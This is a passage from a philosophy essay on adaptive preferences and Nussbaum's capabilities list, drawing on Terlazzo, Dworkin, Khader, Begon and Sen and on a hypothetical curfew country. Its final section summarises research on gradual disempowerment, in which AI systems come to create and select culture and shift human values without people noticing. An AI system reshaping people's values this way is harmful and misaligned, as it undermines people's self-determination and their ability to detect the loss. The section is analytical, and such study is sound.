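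An assessor who says that Bela is owed more food is therefore relying partly on a prediction that people who had enough to eat and could speak freely would agree. For food, this is about as safe as such predictions get, since people who fast, like Carl, rarely argue that nobody should have the option of eating. The prediction is riskier for employment and riskier still for living in relation to animals, so a person who rejects either of those items has a better case than someone who rejects the item on nourishment.

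## Whether a list imposes one conception of the good

A conception of the good is a person's or tradition's full view of what makes a life worth living, and the citizens of any free country hold many different ones. Critics charge that a government that adopts Nussbaum's list sides with some of these views and tells people who hold others that they are wrong about their own lives.

Nussbaum's list includes, for example, opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A celibate monk can accept this item because he may think sex is valuable but have given it up for something he considers better. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* contrasts him with asexual people who consider sexual satisfaction unimportant and believe they flourish without the opportunity for it. If their government declares that a life without this opportunity is not fully human, it contradicts them about their own lives, which they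 are well placed to judge. A believer who thinks she should obey scripture rather than plan her life critically could make the same complaint about practical reason.

Nussbaum's early work is open to the charge that her list imposes one conception of the good. In 1992 she defended what she called "Aristotelian essentialism", the view that the listed capabilities are part of what makes a life human at all. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, classifies this as perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes. Nussbaum's perfectionism was political as well as moral, because she wanted it to guide public policy, but it was limited. She thought that people disagree too much about what makes a life excellent for a government to promote one answer. She also thought that they share a rough idea of what makes a life human,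 though the asexual citizen and the believer don't share all of it.

### Opportunities that nobody has to use

Nussbaum first replies that the government offers capabilities and lets people decide what to do with them. Carl may fast, the monk may stay celibate, and the asexual citizen may ignore an opportunity that means nothing to her. Terlazzo agrees that this deals with coercion, even in the 1992 version, as long as people who see no value in an item are as free to ignore it as people who value it but choose something else.

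Citizens still have to pay for opportunities they don't want, as childless people do when their taxes fund schools, but this is an ordinary part of living with other people. The reply is weaker for parents, because governments require children to attend school. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček 2021) defends compulsory schooling as a mild and legitimate form of coercion, since it shows children a wider range of valuable activities than they would meet at home. But parents who want their daughters to consider only one way of life would object to that wider range.

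The larger problem is that the charge is mainly about the state endorsing one conception of the good, even if it forces nobody to live by it. Suppose a country has an official church that nobody has to attend. Citizens of other faiths can worship as they like, but they may still resent a government that has declared their religion false. The asexual citizen has the same complaint about an official account of a fully human life that includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction.

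### A political agreement

By the late 1990s Nussbaum had a second reply, describing the list as "a specifically political form of liberalism, in the Rawlsian sense". Political liberalism is the view that basic political principles should be acceptable to citizens who hold different reasonable conceptions of the good. Rawls thought that reasonable people living under free institutions will always disagree about religion and morality, so a theory of justice that depends on converting them to a single view is bound to fail. He wanted principles that each citizen could fit, like a module, into her own wider view for her own reasons.

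Protection from violence fits this description well. A Christian may support it because God made every human body, and a utilitarian because violence causes suffering, and neither has to accept the other's reason. Practical reason is a harder case, but the believer only has to agree that citizens are entitled to be able to plan their own lives, even if some of them use that ability to leave her religion. She need not agree that questioning scripture would improve her own life.

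This reply can keep every item on the list and change only the reason for guaranteeing it. Two constitutions could guarantee the same ten capabilities, one on the grounds that no life is fully human without them and the other on the grounds that citizens owe them to one another. An asexual citizen could vote for the second constitution without calling her own life deficient.

A man who believes that women have no claim to schooling would reject the preambles of both constitutions, and a political liberal will call his view unreasonable because it denies women equal standing. So the political version isn't neutral between all conceptions of the good. But every theory of justice has to reject some views of what people owe each other, and one can reject this man's view without telling anyone what would make her own life go well.

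### Letting people live by their convictions and giving them a hearing

Terlazzo doubts that Nussbaum fully moved to political liberalism. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect. A government shows people "primary recognition respect" when it lets them live by their own convictions. It shows them "secondary recognition respect" when it also treats them as authorities on their own good, whose convictions deserve a serious hearing. She argues that Nussbaum secures only the first.

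A defender of Nussbaum might reply that nobody is owed agreement. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished the respect we owe everyone as a person from the respect people earn by doing something well, and perhaps the government withholds only the second kind from citizens whose moral reasoning it finds unimpressive. Terlazzo accepts this reply for individuals, who have freedom of conscience and may think what they like of their neighbours' values, but a state has no conscience to exercise and has obligations to all its citizens.

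Terlazzo thinks that official claims about moral truth divide citizens into those with true beliefs and those with false ones. Most laws don't raise this problem. The American constitution gives each state two senators, which settles how people will share a political system without implying that anyone who prefers a different number has bad values. The Declaration of Independence, by contrast, presents human equality as a truth. Terlazzo connects her concern with Rawls's view that a just society must support people's self-respect, including their confidence that their plans are worth carrying out. People find it harder to keep that confidence when their own government denies that their plans have any value.

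The Declaration is an awkward example for her, since few people would want a government to stop affirming equality out of respect for those who deny it. Terlazzo concedes that other duties, such as the German state's duty to protect the people whom neo-Nazis target, may sometimes outweigh this kind of respect. The example also concerns how people should regard each other, whereas secondary recognition respect is chiefly about each person's authority over her own good. Her objection is therefore strongest against official claims about what is good for the person who disagrees with them.

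Even after her change of mind, Nussbaum made claims that sound like this. She wrote that the capabilities have value in themselves because they make a life "fully human", and she called her theory "partially comprehensive", which suggests that it goes beyond politics. She could drop this language without removing anything from the list. But Terlazzo also argues that perfectionism is built into the idea of an internal capability, which would be much harder to remove.

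The argument starts with someone whose upbringing taught him to think only of his own interests. He was born with the capacity to care about others and has neighbours to care about, but because he sees no value in caring, he is in a real sense unable to do it. Similarly, it is hard to see how a woman could have the capability for sexual satisfaction if she thinks sex is disgusting. So having some capabilities seems to require appreciating their value. On Nussbaum's account, people can meaningfully decline to do something only if they have the capability to do it. It would follow that nobody can freely turn down one of these items unless she already thinks it is valuable.

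This argument does not hold for most of the list, because people can take an option seriously and still decide against it, as Mohammed did with university. Terlazzo herself describes internal capability as including "the space to value", which allows for that decision. The argument works better for caring about other people, because seeing that others matter is a large part of being able to care about them.

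Terlazzo has a better argument about people whose views began in deprivation. Terlazzo grew up in a community that expected girls to go to school. If she had nevertheless come to believe that it was wrong for women to go to school, Nussbaum might count her view as reliable, because she had the opportunity all along. Another woman might form the same belief without any chance of schooling, later get that chance, think the matter over and keep her belief. If Nussbaum judges preferences that began in deprivation by their content, this woman's preference will count as adaptive until she changes it. Her society, which had denied her an education, would then refuse to listen to her for reasons it would not apply to a luckier woman. Begon's test avoids this result.

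Terlazzo suggests calling a preference adaptive when the person would be very unlikely to keep it after considered reflection in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's would still be useful, because fear, hunger and ignorance are likely to hinder such reflection. But if a preference survived, the government would have no right to call it mistaken. Terlazzo mentions women who want to have their own genitals cut and sincerely find uncut genitals ugly. She objects to a state telling such women that their considered conviction could never be compatible with a flourishing life. Her objection does not extend to a mother who has the same conviction about her daughter's body, since the mother's authority over her own good does not give her authority over her daughter's.

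### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

Terlazzo thinks that overriding people's convictions about their own good is disrespectful. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it would also fail to help them. He argued in several works around 1990, including the lecture *Justice and the Good Life* (1990), that nothing makes a person's life better against her own convictions. The philosopher Will Kymlicka also accepted this principle, called the endorsement constraint, and wrote that "no life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person rejects.

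The constraint allows some kinds of paternalism. A seat-belt law may help a driver stay alive, which she already wants. Dworkin objected to attempts to improve people's lives by the standard of values they don't hold, such as making an atheist pray for the good of his soul. If the atheist still thinks prayer is pointless, praying does not make his life better.

Dworkin allowed that approval can come after a person has been made to do something, as when a child whose parents made her practise the piano grows up to be glad that they did. But he did not count approval produced by methods that weaken the person's ability to reflect on whether the change was a good one, such as threats and brainwashing. A government therefore can't meet the constraint by frightening the atheist into approving of prayer.

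The same exclusion affects Bela. If years of fear and shame have left her unable to consider whether women should eat last, her approval doesn't show that eating last is good for her. It also doesn't follow that she endorses equal shares, because the constraint doesn't establish what she would approve of if she could think freely.

Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist, argued that the endorsement constraint is either implausible or too weak to support its conclusion. As Sládeček explains, the strong version is that an activity has no value unless the person engaged in it believes it does. Kafka was unhappy with much of his writing, but that did not make it worthless. On the weak version, endorsement adds value to an activity that may already have some. Suppose endorsement doubles an activity's value. Endorsing an evening of gambling would then raise its value from 2 to 4, but an unendorsed evening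 of music worth 6 would still be better. The weak version therefore does not rule out a government pushing people towards music.

A defender of Dworkin can accept that Kafka's novels are good but doubt that writing them made his life good for him, so the case is not decisive. The example of a father who wrongly thinks himself useless supports Hurka's point better. His children love him and he looks after them well, but he believes that none of it is worth anything. It is hard to accept that the years he spends raising them add nothing good to his life.

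The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson pressed a similar dilemma against Dworkin. People sometimes make important mistakes about what is worthwhile, and Wilkinson argued that for some of these the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. He also thought that it gives no sensible answer when people change their minds. A nun might be devoted to her convent for forty years and then lose her faith. If her final view decides the matter, forty happy years become worthless in retrospect. If the view held at the time decides it, the piano lessons can never benefit the child who hated them, however grateful she becomes. And if approval at either time is enough, a government can force almost anything on people as long as they come to approve of it by honest means. Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, roughly the idea that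 people should live by their own convictions, but Wilkinson did not think that this value supported rejecting paternalism.

Sládeček defends the more moderate position that a government may influence what people endorse if it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. A council that builds running paths has not wronged a man who prefers reality television. Where tradition makes it hard for girls to continue their education, the state may give them more options and criticise the tradition. But if some girls know about these options and still choose the traditional role, the state must not punish them or make their choice more expensive. Sládeček adds that a government would go too far if it officially declared people's worthless activities to be degrading, which is close to Terlazzo's complaint about official truths.

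The constraint is only about what improves a life, so it does not determine what Bela is owed. It gives the organisers of a food programme a reason not to force a meal on her, but no reason to leave her out when they decide how many meals to provide.

Dworkin thought that people should have equal resources, and he didn't base their claims on how well their lives were going. His test was whether anyone would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to her own. By itself, this test can miss inequalities that people have adapted to, because a woman who approves of eating last may not prefer her husband's bundle. Dworkin also wanted people to have been free to form and examine their convictions before anyone applied the test, so he too needed to explain when approval counts.

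Nussbaum also can't simply borrow Dworkin's endorsement constraint to defend her list. *Liberal Equality* (Clayton 2014) raises a worry from Rawls that resting political morality on a view about living well, as Dworkin's whole approach does, threatens citizens' political autonomy. Someone who believes that baptism saves infants, who can't endorse anything, will reject the constraint. A government that justified its restraint by appeal to Dworkin would be taking sides against that believer.

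### Khader's open perfectionism

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts the label that Nussbaum came to avoid. One way of avoiding perfectionism is to say that adaptive preferences are simply the ones people did not form autonomously. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argued that this identifies the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance, and suggested that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) provides a minimal one. It defines an adaptive preference by three conditions:

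1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Unlike Elster, Khader does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. She also avoids saying that the bad conditions caused it, because that would portray the person as a mere victim. The third condition is her main concession to people who disagree with her about flourishing. If we had no reason to think Bela would change her mind after years of eating well and thinking about it, her preference for eating last would not be adaptive, however bad it was for her.

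Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. She keeps the account of flourishing vague so that people from different cultures can accept it, and leaves the details to discussion with the people concerned. A development worker who met Bela would start from the rough idea that severe undernourishment is bad for anyone. The worker would check whether Bela actually preferred to eat last or just lacked better options. Then she would discuss with Bela and other women in the village what a good life would involve for them and what was preventing it, and together they would decide what to change. If eating last was a rational response to Bela's circumstances, the worker would try to change those circumstances rather than Bela's preferences.

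People rarely give up on their own good altogether. Khader thinks they fail to want it only in some parts of their lives, as Jayamma did when she accepted low wages but fiercely defended her bodily integrity. A development worker can build on the parts in which someone already stands up for herself.

The approach depends on people wanting to flourish, at least on reflection, and Khader admits that people who don't are difficult cases for her. It also depends on fair discussion, since a villager who hopes for a grant may agree with whatever the worker seems to believe. And people agree on a vague account of flourishing partly because it resolves very little. Almost everyone accepts that starvation is bad, but the villagers and the worker might agree that people need "respect" while disagreeing about whether a wife who eats last is respected.

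Khader argues that treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy would encourage practitioners to urge people to abandon their values. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that even if such advice would be wrong, it doesn't follow that the preferences are autonomous.

### Three errors

Khader warns practitioners about three ways of wrongly identifying an adaptive preference. The first is to mistake a constraint for a fact about someone's psychology. Choices show only how people rank the options they have. The factory worker in Konya hoped for a friend at the hospital because he couldn't safely demand insurance, so a workshop on his low expectations wouldn't have helped him.

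A practitioner can also miss a trade-off. In one of Khader's examples, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband although he might infect her with HIV. She has decided that angering him would be worse, because she may lose her income and her physical safety. She doesn't undervalue her health or lack the nerve to refuse. Training her to be assertive could get her hurt, whereas an income of her own might let her refuse.

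*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* considers a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl will survive only by marrying a man with money. The paper reads Khader's taxonomy as counting such forced choices as one kind of adaptive preference, and argues that they should not count, because an adaptive preference is a trait of the person's psychology. That seems the more useful way to use the term, since the mother's problem is a lack of food and her preferences are fine.

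The third error is to mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. A family with no permanent house may be destitute, or may be prosperous herders who move with their animals and would hate to live any other way. A surveyor working from a list is especially likely to make this mistake, because the herders do lack an item on it. The surveyor could usually tell the two cases apart by asking whether the family could settle if it wanted to.

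*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but objects to the word "preference", which it would replace with four others: beliefs, choices, desires and values. Applied to Bela, the distinction might look like this:

| What has adapted | Bela's version | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | Women need much less food than men | Evidence |
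| A choice | She takes the smallest portion to avoid a quarrel | Safety from the quarrel |
| A desire | She no longer wants a full meal | Some months of eating well |
| A value | A good wife eats last | Persuasion, perhaps at a high cost to her |

Values are the hardest of the four to change without doing harm, because a person's sense of who she is may depend on them. The article argues that trying to change them is likely to cause inner conflict and distress, and to leave people less able to act. Some values are also sacred, meaning that a community treats them as infinitely important and that even deliberating about them violates them. This is a serious problem for Khader, whose method is deliberation. If Bela regards eating last as a sacred duty, inviting her to discuss its advantages and disadvantages may insult her. That is a reason to put food within her reach and say little about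 her duties.

### Accounts that also require a lack of autonomy

Khader's third condition is hard to explain on perfectionist grounds alone. A preference that is bad for a person remains bad for her even if she would keep it in better conditions. The natural reason to leave it alone is that it has been shown to be truly her own, which is a point about autonomy. Weimer (2017), in *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences*, argues that respecting people's agency requires attention to autonomy, but that an account based only on autonomy would be a poor political tool. Weimer therefore considers mixed accounts, on which a preference is adaptive only if it is incompatible with basic flourishing and the person did not hold it autonomously.

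Weimer outlines two accounts of autonomy, which differ over what kind of alternatives a person needs. On the first, she must have been able to recognise and consider alternatives that were genuinely valuable. The second requires only that she had alternatives she herself thought worth serious reflection, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Suppose a woman can stay with a husband who hits her or go back to a father who hits her, and after much thought she stays. The first account would allow us to call her preference adaptive, because neither option was valuable. The second might not, because she took both seriously.

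Weimer thinks the first account is better for political purposes and the second is better at respecting agency. He chooses the second because he thinks respect should have priority here. This would be disturbing if public help depended on having an adaptive preference, since the woman would then get none. But she has a claim to be safe from violence whatever we call her preference, so a refuge can offer her a room without first establishing that something is wrong with what she wants. The label matters instead for deciding whether anyone should publicly question her values, and Weimer's caution about that is sensible.

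### Disability

Disabled people are a hard test for all these accounts, because many of them report that their lives are going well and have good reason to resent the suggestion that they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes thinks Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach makes this suggestion unavoidable. As Barnes reads her, Nussbaum counts a physical disability as the absence of one or more basic goods, such as bodily health, so a disabled life can never be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. Nussbaum would then have to treat a disabled woman's satisfaction with her life as a way of coping with a tragedy.

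Barnes would distrust only preferences that come from outside influences such as injustice or abuse. She regards a disability as a fact about the person herself, like sex or sexuality. Being gay may make a man's life harder in some places, but nobody should conclude that he is deceived when he is glad to be gay. Barnes thinks disabled people deserve the same trust.

Begon accepts much of Barnes's criticism of Nussbaum but denies that all disabilities are alike. Begon argues that some impairments, including deafness, blindness, restricted growth and many difficulties with mobility, remove a central capability only in a badly arranged society. A deaf man may be unable to get a proper education or a decent job, mainly because hearing people designed schools and workplaces for themselves. In a largely deaf society that communicated by signing, he would have both. Other impairments, such as chronic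 pain and severe paralysis, remove a central capability however well other people behave. Technology can move an impairment from the second group to the first. Someone who can't walk lacks mobility until she gets a wheelchair, and from then on the obstacles are steps and narrow doors.

On this view, a deaf woman who is content to be deaf need not be rejecting anything on the list. Barnes assumed that the woman lacks the capability to use her senses, but Begon replies that this capability does not require all five senses. Begon cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and described a world full of life and beauty that she knew through touch. Nussbaum insists that disabled people can and should have the entire range of central capabilities. If so, both Nussbaum and Begon can take the deaf woman's satisfaction at face value.

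Begon's test would still set aside some disabled people's views about what belongs on the list, but not because of their impairments. A man whom employers have always turned away might reasonably conclude that meaningful work is unimportant, whether he is deaf or hearing. In either case, the remedy is to offer him work and then listen to what he thinks of it.

Begon accepts an uncomfortable consequence of her distinction. If a society removed every disadvantage that now comes with deafness, deaf people would have no claim to a cure, even if one existed and some of them badly wanted it. She compares them with very ugly people who would like not to be ugly, but whom nobody owes beauty. In practice, most societies will never get everyone to learn sign language, so they may well have to offer cochlear implants instead.

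This conclusion depends on how broadly we describe the item. If the list required being able to hear, every deaf person would fall below the threshold and Barnes's objection would succeed. Begon replies that a life without hearing is not undignified, and that anyone who thinks otherwise has to show why. But most of the people who specify the capabilities can hear, so they could easily make Khader's third error. Begon suggests that capability theorists should give disabled people's experience more prominence when they spell out what each capability means.

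Chronic pain is different, because it removes a central capability in any society. Begon gives people with chronic pain no more of a veto over the list than people with severe paralysis, though she knows of no research on whether any of them would want one. But a woman in constant pain who says she has a good life may well be right, and she still has a claim to treatment. Her doctors can offer it because the pain is bad and they can reduce it, without telling her that her life has been less than fully human. If her government told her that, she would have the same complaint as the asexual citizen.

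## When a whole population has adapted

The doctor who finds Bela undernourished presumably has enough to eat himself. Men earned more than women at Jayamma's kiln, and the officials who came to the village in Andhra Pradesh already knew what clean water was. In cases like these, a deprived group lives alongside people who have what it lacks, and who can notice that others are going without, describe the missing capability, and argue for it.

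Most of a population can adapt to its circumstances. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote in a British prison that the British had treated India as an enormous country house, with themselves in the best rooms and Indians in the servants' hall. He was surprised that most Indians had accepted this as natural and hoped at most for promotion upstairs. Nussbaum quotes him to show that recognising adaptation can start a demand for freedom and need not insult the people who adapted. But even in this case the alternative was visible, because Indians could see how the British lived in India, and Nehru had studied in England.

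An adapted population is a community in which most people have come to accept or approve of the conditions that shaped their wants. It is hardest to assess when nobody in it has the missing capability, and when the people who draw up and apply the list of capabilities have adapted too.

Suppose a country imposes a curfew after a wave of street violence. Nobody, including ministers, may go out after eight in the evening. The curfew stays in place after the violence falls. Eighty years later, nine in ten adults want to keep it. They like their quiet evenings and think walking about at midnight is slightly mad.

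These people lack something on Nussbaum's list, the ability to move about freely, and their approval doesn't change that. But the same item also covers safety from violence, so a citizen could reply that people in her country have learned which part matters more. She may be right, though nobody there is well placed to tell.

### How adaptation gets back into the standard

Robeyns points out in LibreTexts that adaptation is a problem for capability theories that let people choose the list democratically. A group that has grown up with low aspirations may leave out a capability because its members think it is unachievable, even though some social changes would make it achievable. If only one group has adapted, others can argue with it or outvote it. But in the curfew country everyone has adapted, so even a fair vote would leave night-time movement off the list.

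Leaving the list to a philosopher doesn't avoid this problem. Nussbaum's method starts from the moral judgements a person is surest of. A philosopher who grew up under the curfew might be sure that people need food, schooling and safety, but never consider that they need to be able to go out at night.

Robeyns also worries about options that people have but don't use. Someone may wrongly believe that an option is closed to her, or that she ought not to take it, and an assessor who assumes that her preferences haven't adapted will record a free choice. Suppose the government lifts the curfew on Saturdays and almost everyone stays at home. This assessor will report that people are able to go out but choose not to.

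For large surveys, Robeyns suggests checking whether aspirations differ by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did by looking at teenagers' backgrounds. She warns that this check won't always let researchers correct the data. In the curfew country it wouldn't even reveal a problem, because rich and poor, men and women, stay at home in the same proportions.

The number of people who leave an option unused also matters. The university will still be there next year if Mohammed doesn't go, but if nobody goes out on Saturday nights, the buses stop running, the cafés close, and anyone who does go out finds empty streets. People are then still formally free to go out, but they no longer have the capability.

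Thresholds can fall too, usually by small steps. One legislature might set a midnight curfew and still regard its citizens as free to move about. The next legislature, used to that curfew, might move it to ten o'clock, and the one after that to eight. Each change seems small to the legislators making it, and "free movement" stays on the list of capabilities throughout.

Nussbaum (2014) wants the list to be more demanding than this. She argues that we come to see why education is an entitlement partly by considering what happens to people without it, whose human capabilities are, in Adam Smith's phrase, "mutilated and deformed". This argument works well when some people have been to school, but where nobody has, the damage may look like the ordinary limits of human beings.

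Finally, a population can have no one left who has known both conditions. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* summarises the economist Timur Kuran's explanation of how ideas disappear. People hide opinions that others would consider uncivil or immoral. As public discussion changes, they may also abandon those opinions in private, so that the "unthinkable" becomes "unthought". In the curfew country, people who missed their midnight walks may have stopped mentioning them long before they died.

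Kuran's theory is also a reason to doubt that a population has adapted as thoroughly as it seems. If dissenters are hiding their views, each may think she is nearly alone. Once enough of them speak up, the rest may quickly follow. An anonymous survey might find that far fewer than nine in ten really want the curfew.

### Expectations that fall

In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon holds that a list of capabilities reflects the reasonable expectations of its time, both in which capabilities it includes and in what it means to have them. Her reason is feasibility, since it makes little sense to say that justice required modern medicine in 1550. So she thinks the widows of 1944 had a claim to better health and equally ill sixteenth-century villagers did not.

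This seems right when expectations rise because medicine has improved, but much less so when they fall. Suppose that people in 2100 could still provide today's health care but have come to expect no more than the villagers did. If their expectations determine the list, they have everything on it and are not deprived. Their preferences also pass Begon's test, because it requires only that people had the central capabilities of their own time. By expecting less, they would lose their claim to health care and also count as reliable judges of whether they should have it.

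Begon can reply that the expectations have to be reasonable. She ties them to technological and social advancement, and people who could easily have good health care have no good reason to expect less. On this reading, the list depends on what is possible, whatever people are used to. It would shrink only if a society lost the means to provide something, as it might after a war.

The reply is less helpful with the curfew, because nothing technical stops people from walking about at night. Their view of what they can reasonably ask of one another has changed, and someone has to decide whether that change was a social advance. If the people who draw up the list decide, they will probably say it was. A safer version of Begon's view would allow items to be added to the list when expectations rise, but when expectations fall, it would allow an item to be removed only if there was evidence that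 it had become impossible.

### When everyone refuses to go back

Nussbaum's one-way argument relies on people who lack a capability and welcome it when they get it, and on people who have it and won't give it up.

The curfew country has only one group. Its members refuse to go back to the old nights, as we would expect if the country had learned that quiet, safe evenings are better, or if people had simply got used to the curfew. Nobody has returned to life without a curfew. If some people had, we could begin to separate the two explanations. If they had soon come to love the night and refused a new curfew, their preference would have reversed like that of Elster's city dweller.

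Such refusals are not always adaptation. An English list of basic entitlements from 1750 might have included a husband's authority over his household. Hardly anyone in England wants that back, and most people are confident that the country learned something by giving it up. But people's unwillingness to return does not alone distinguish England from the curfew country.

The item on other species in Nussbaum's list already works like this, since she accepts that people can get used to living with or without nature. If a whole nation moved to cities and was content there, its contentment would not be evidence that its people had lost nothing.

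Even witnesses who had lived both ways might not settle the matter. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider decisions that change people so much that they might be happy whichever option they chose. There is then no single better choice by their own judgement. A woman who spent ten years under the curfew and ten years without it might truthfully say, in both periods, that she was glad to live as she did. Paul and Sunstein think comparing people's welfare might still resolve some of these cases, although such different goods may be hard to weigh against each other.

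### Evidence that could separate learning from adaptation

Researchers can measure some harms without asking people whether they mind them. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compares people's reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people. The reports substantially understated how common both diseases were. This underreporting doesn't show that the patients had adapted, since hypertension often has no symptoms, but the tests would have found the disease either way.

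Whole populations can also report their health in misleading ways. Sen noted that people in Kerala reported worse health than people in Bihar, India's poorest region, although people in Kerala lived much longer. *'In general, how do you feel today?'*, which reviews research on self-rated health and ageing in India, contrasts Sen's distrust of such reports with the view that they are valuable in themselves, because how people perceive their health largely determines whether they seek care. Onur and Velamuri add that people's ratings of their overall health do predict mortality. The reports therefore have some value, though they are a poor way to find a particular disease.

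Tests like these are most useful for items such as health and nourishment. In the curfew country, hospital records might show fewer stabbings, which would count in the curfew's favour, but they wouldn't show how much an evening out is worth.

We can also check whether people know what they are rejecting. A woman who has learned that a well is contaminated can say what is wrong with it, and a stranger can test the water. Citizens who support the curfew may believe that the streets were never safe at night, even though old court records show that they were safe for a century before the violence. If they changed their minds after seeing the records, their support had rested on a mistake. If they could describe what their great-grandparents had enjoyed and still preferred the curfew, that would be better evidence of learning, though not proof.

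The government could also run a trial, lifting the curfew for three years in twenty towns chosen by lot, keeping the buses running, and then asking residents whether they wanted the curfew back. A trial of a few weeks would mostly show that people dislike change. If the towns voted to bring the curfew back, its supporters would have evidence that they now lack. A vote against bringing it back would suggest that the earlier support had been largely habit, though it wouldn't prove that the curfew had been a loss, because residents might only have adapted again.

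Sen would also consult outsiders. He follows Adam Smith, who thought that we can't judge our own sentiments unless we view them from "a certain distance", as other people see them. Sen's examples of practices to examine this way are the stoning of adulterous women in the Taliban's Afghanistan and the use of capital punishment in the United States. Outsiders have adapted to their own conditions too, so a visitor may object to a place only because it is unlike home. But because those conditions are different, outsiders are less likely to have the same blind spots as the local population.

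People can consult outsiders without siding with foreigners against the locals. Sen observes that supposedly foreign criticisms often match those of dissenters inside the country, and that treating Iranian dissidents as ambassadors of Western values insults them. If the whole world had adapted, no outsiders would be left to ask. But Smith also recommended considering how other people would be likely to see us, so citizens could still read diaries and novels from before the curfew, though they couldn't question the writers.

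### Needs that resist culture

Nussbaum worries about regimes that justify themselves by appealing to desires they created. She admits that this worry would be powerful if people's desires were entirely adaptive, though she adds that it would then be unclear what else anyone could appeal to. She replies that some wants resist culture, naming food, mobility, security, health and the use of reason. In her view, this is why regimes that fail to provide health, basic security or liberty are unstable.

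This is plausible for acute needs, since it is hard to imagine a culture teaching people not to notice that they are starving. But the women in Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and didn't think they were, which suggests that culture can greatly blunt a need without removing it. A permanent desire for mobility also doesn't determine how much mobility people are owed. Citizens who walk about freely all day may have satisfied that desire and no longer want the mobility that the curfew took away.

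The reply is weakest when applied to what people want for one another, as the story of Haimanti's husband suggested. A whole population could stop caring whether other people's children went to school, and no permanent need would make them care again.

Universal adaptation also matters here because Nussbaum concedes that a long and pervasive absence of desire for the listed capabilities would weaken the case for them. She could reply that the curfew country is no such case, because only informed desire counts and its citizens have never known the alternative. But then, while the citizens' contentment doesn't count against night-time movement, nobody's desire counts in its favour either. Only the moral argument is left to support the item, and it has to persuade people who grew up under the curfew.

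### Fixed lists and revisable lists

One response is to fix the list of capabilities before people adapt, but a fixed list permanently omits whatever its writers overlooked. Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedoms that earlier writers had recognised dimly or not at all, such as freedom from fixed family roles. Which capabilities are important also changes with circumstances. He thinks India in 1947 could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made such communication an important capability. A final list that left it out would have given it zero weight in every future assessment.

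If people can revise the list, it will reflect discoveries like these, but they can also mistake a loss caused by adaptation for a discovery. The citizens of the curfew country would delete night-time movement and call this progress, just as English people call it progress that husbands lost their authority over their wives. A fixed list, however, may leave out real moral learning.

A society could reduce both risks by entrenching a short core list of capabilities and leaving the rest open. Nussbaum wants to protect basic opportunities from the whims of majorities, and Sen, though he dislikes final lists, expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list. The best candidates are goods whose absence does visible damage whether or not anyone minds, such as nourishment and safety from violence. The core should also include what people need to notice their mistakes, such as education,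 free speech and news of how others live. Its thresholds should be concrete, because "able to read a newspaper" is harder to weaken than "adequately educated".

Putting a capability in a constitution doesn't guarantee that anyone will have it. Nussbaum describes North Korea's constitution as full of insincere promises, and even sincere judges who had grown up under the curfew might interpret freedom of movement as freedom to go out until eight. A core short enough to win wide agreement would protect people from the worst losses, but it probably wouldn't cover going out at night.

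For items outside the core, a society could require more evidence to remove an item than to add one. For example, it might add an item by a simple majority but remove one only after two large majorities twenty years apart. An unnecessary item wastes money, but nobody has to use it. Wrongly removing an item is worse because it leaves people without something they are owed, and the mistake becomes harder to discover once nobody remembers having had it.

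This rule requires a way of telling additions from removals. Supporters of the curfew could say they were adding a right to quiet and safe streets, so anyone applying the rule would have to look at what people would no longer be able to do, however the proposal was described. The rule also tends to lengthen the list, and a long list can draw money away from the items that matter most. And if reformers could never meet the burden of proof, the list would be fixed in practice.

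A heavier burden of proof only gives people time to look for evidence, while keeping the alternative available supplies some. If the curfew country had exempted one city from the start, it would still have people who had lived without a curfew, night buses, and a place where curious citizens could spend a month. People who moved there would not be typical, so the city would provide weaker evidence than towns chosen by lot. Ordinary people would also need to be able to afford the journey.

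A village can keep a craft alive, but some capabilities can't survive on that scale, such as voting in national elections after a country has abolished them. A country also shouldn't preserve every alternative, since it would be wrong to leave some children without schooling just to have a comparison. The case for preserving an alternative is strongest when it gives people a capability that everyone else has lost.

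None of these measures protects a capability that nobody has thought to list. People could lose it gradually, without a vote or a trial, because nothing on the list would cover it. Their best chance of noticing the loss is probably to meet people from a society that still has the capability.

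## Judging values reshaped by AI with a capability list

A curfew begins on a known date and stops at the border, so citizens living under it could compare their lives with old diaries or with life in a neighbouring country. Changes that come through songs, news, friendships and advice are harder to date. If the same few AI systems supplied these things everywhere, there might also be no unaffected country to use for comparison.

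*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could change human culture without any AI system trying to seize power. Until now, stories, customs and beliefs have needed people to create them, pass them on and choose between them. A custom that badly harmed the people who kept it tended to die out when their communities failed. If AI systems do most of the creating, passing on and choosing, this check weakens, and customs that do people no good could spread further.

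People might not object when AI reshapes their values, because culture shapes what they want. Kulveit and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and Sahoo (2026) makes it the central point of *Memetic Capture*. Unlike people who can't find work, who know they have lost something, people whose values have shifted may notice only that they now want different things.

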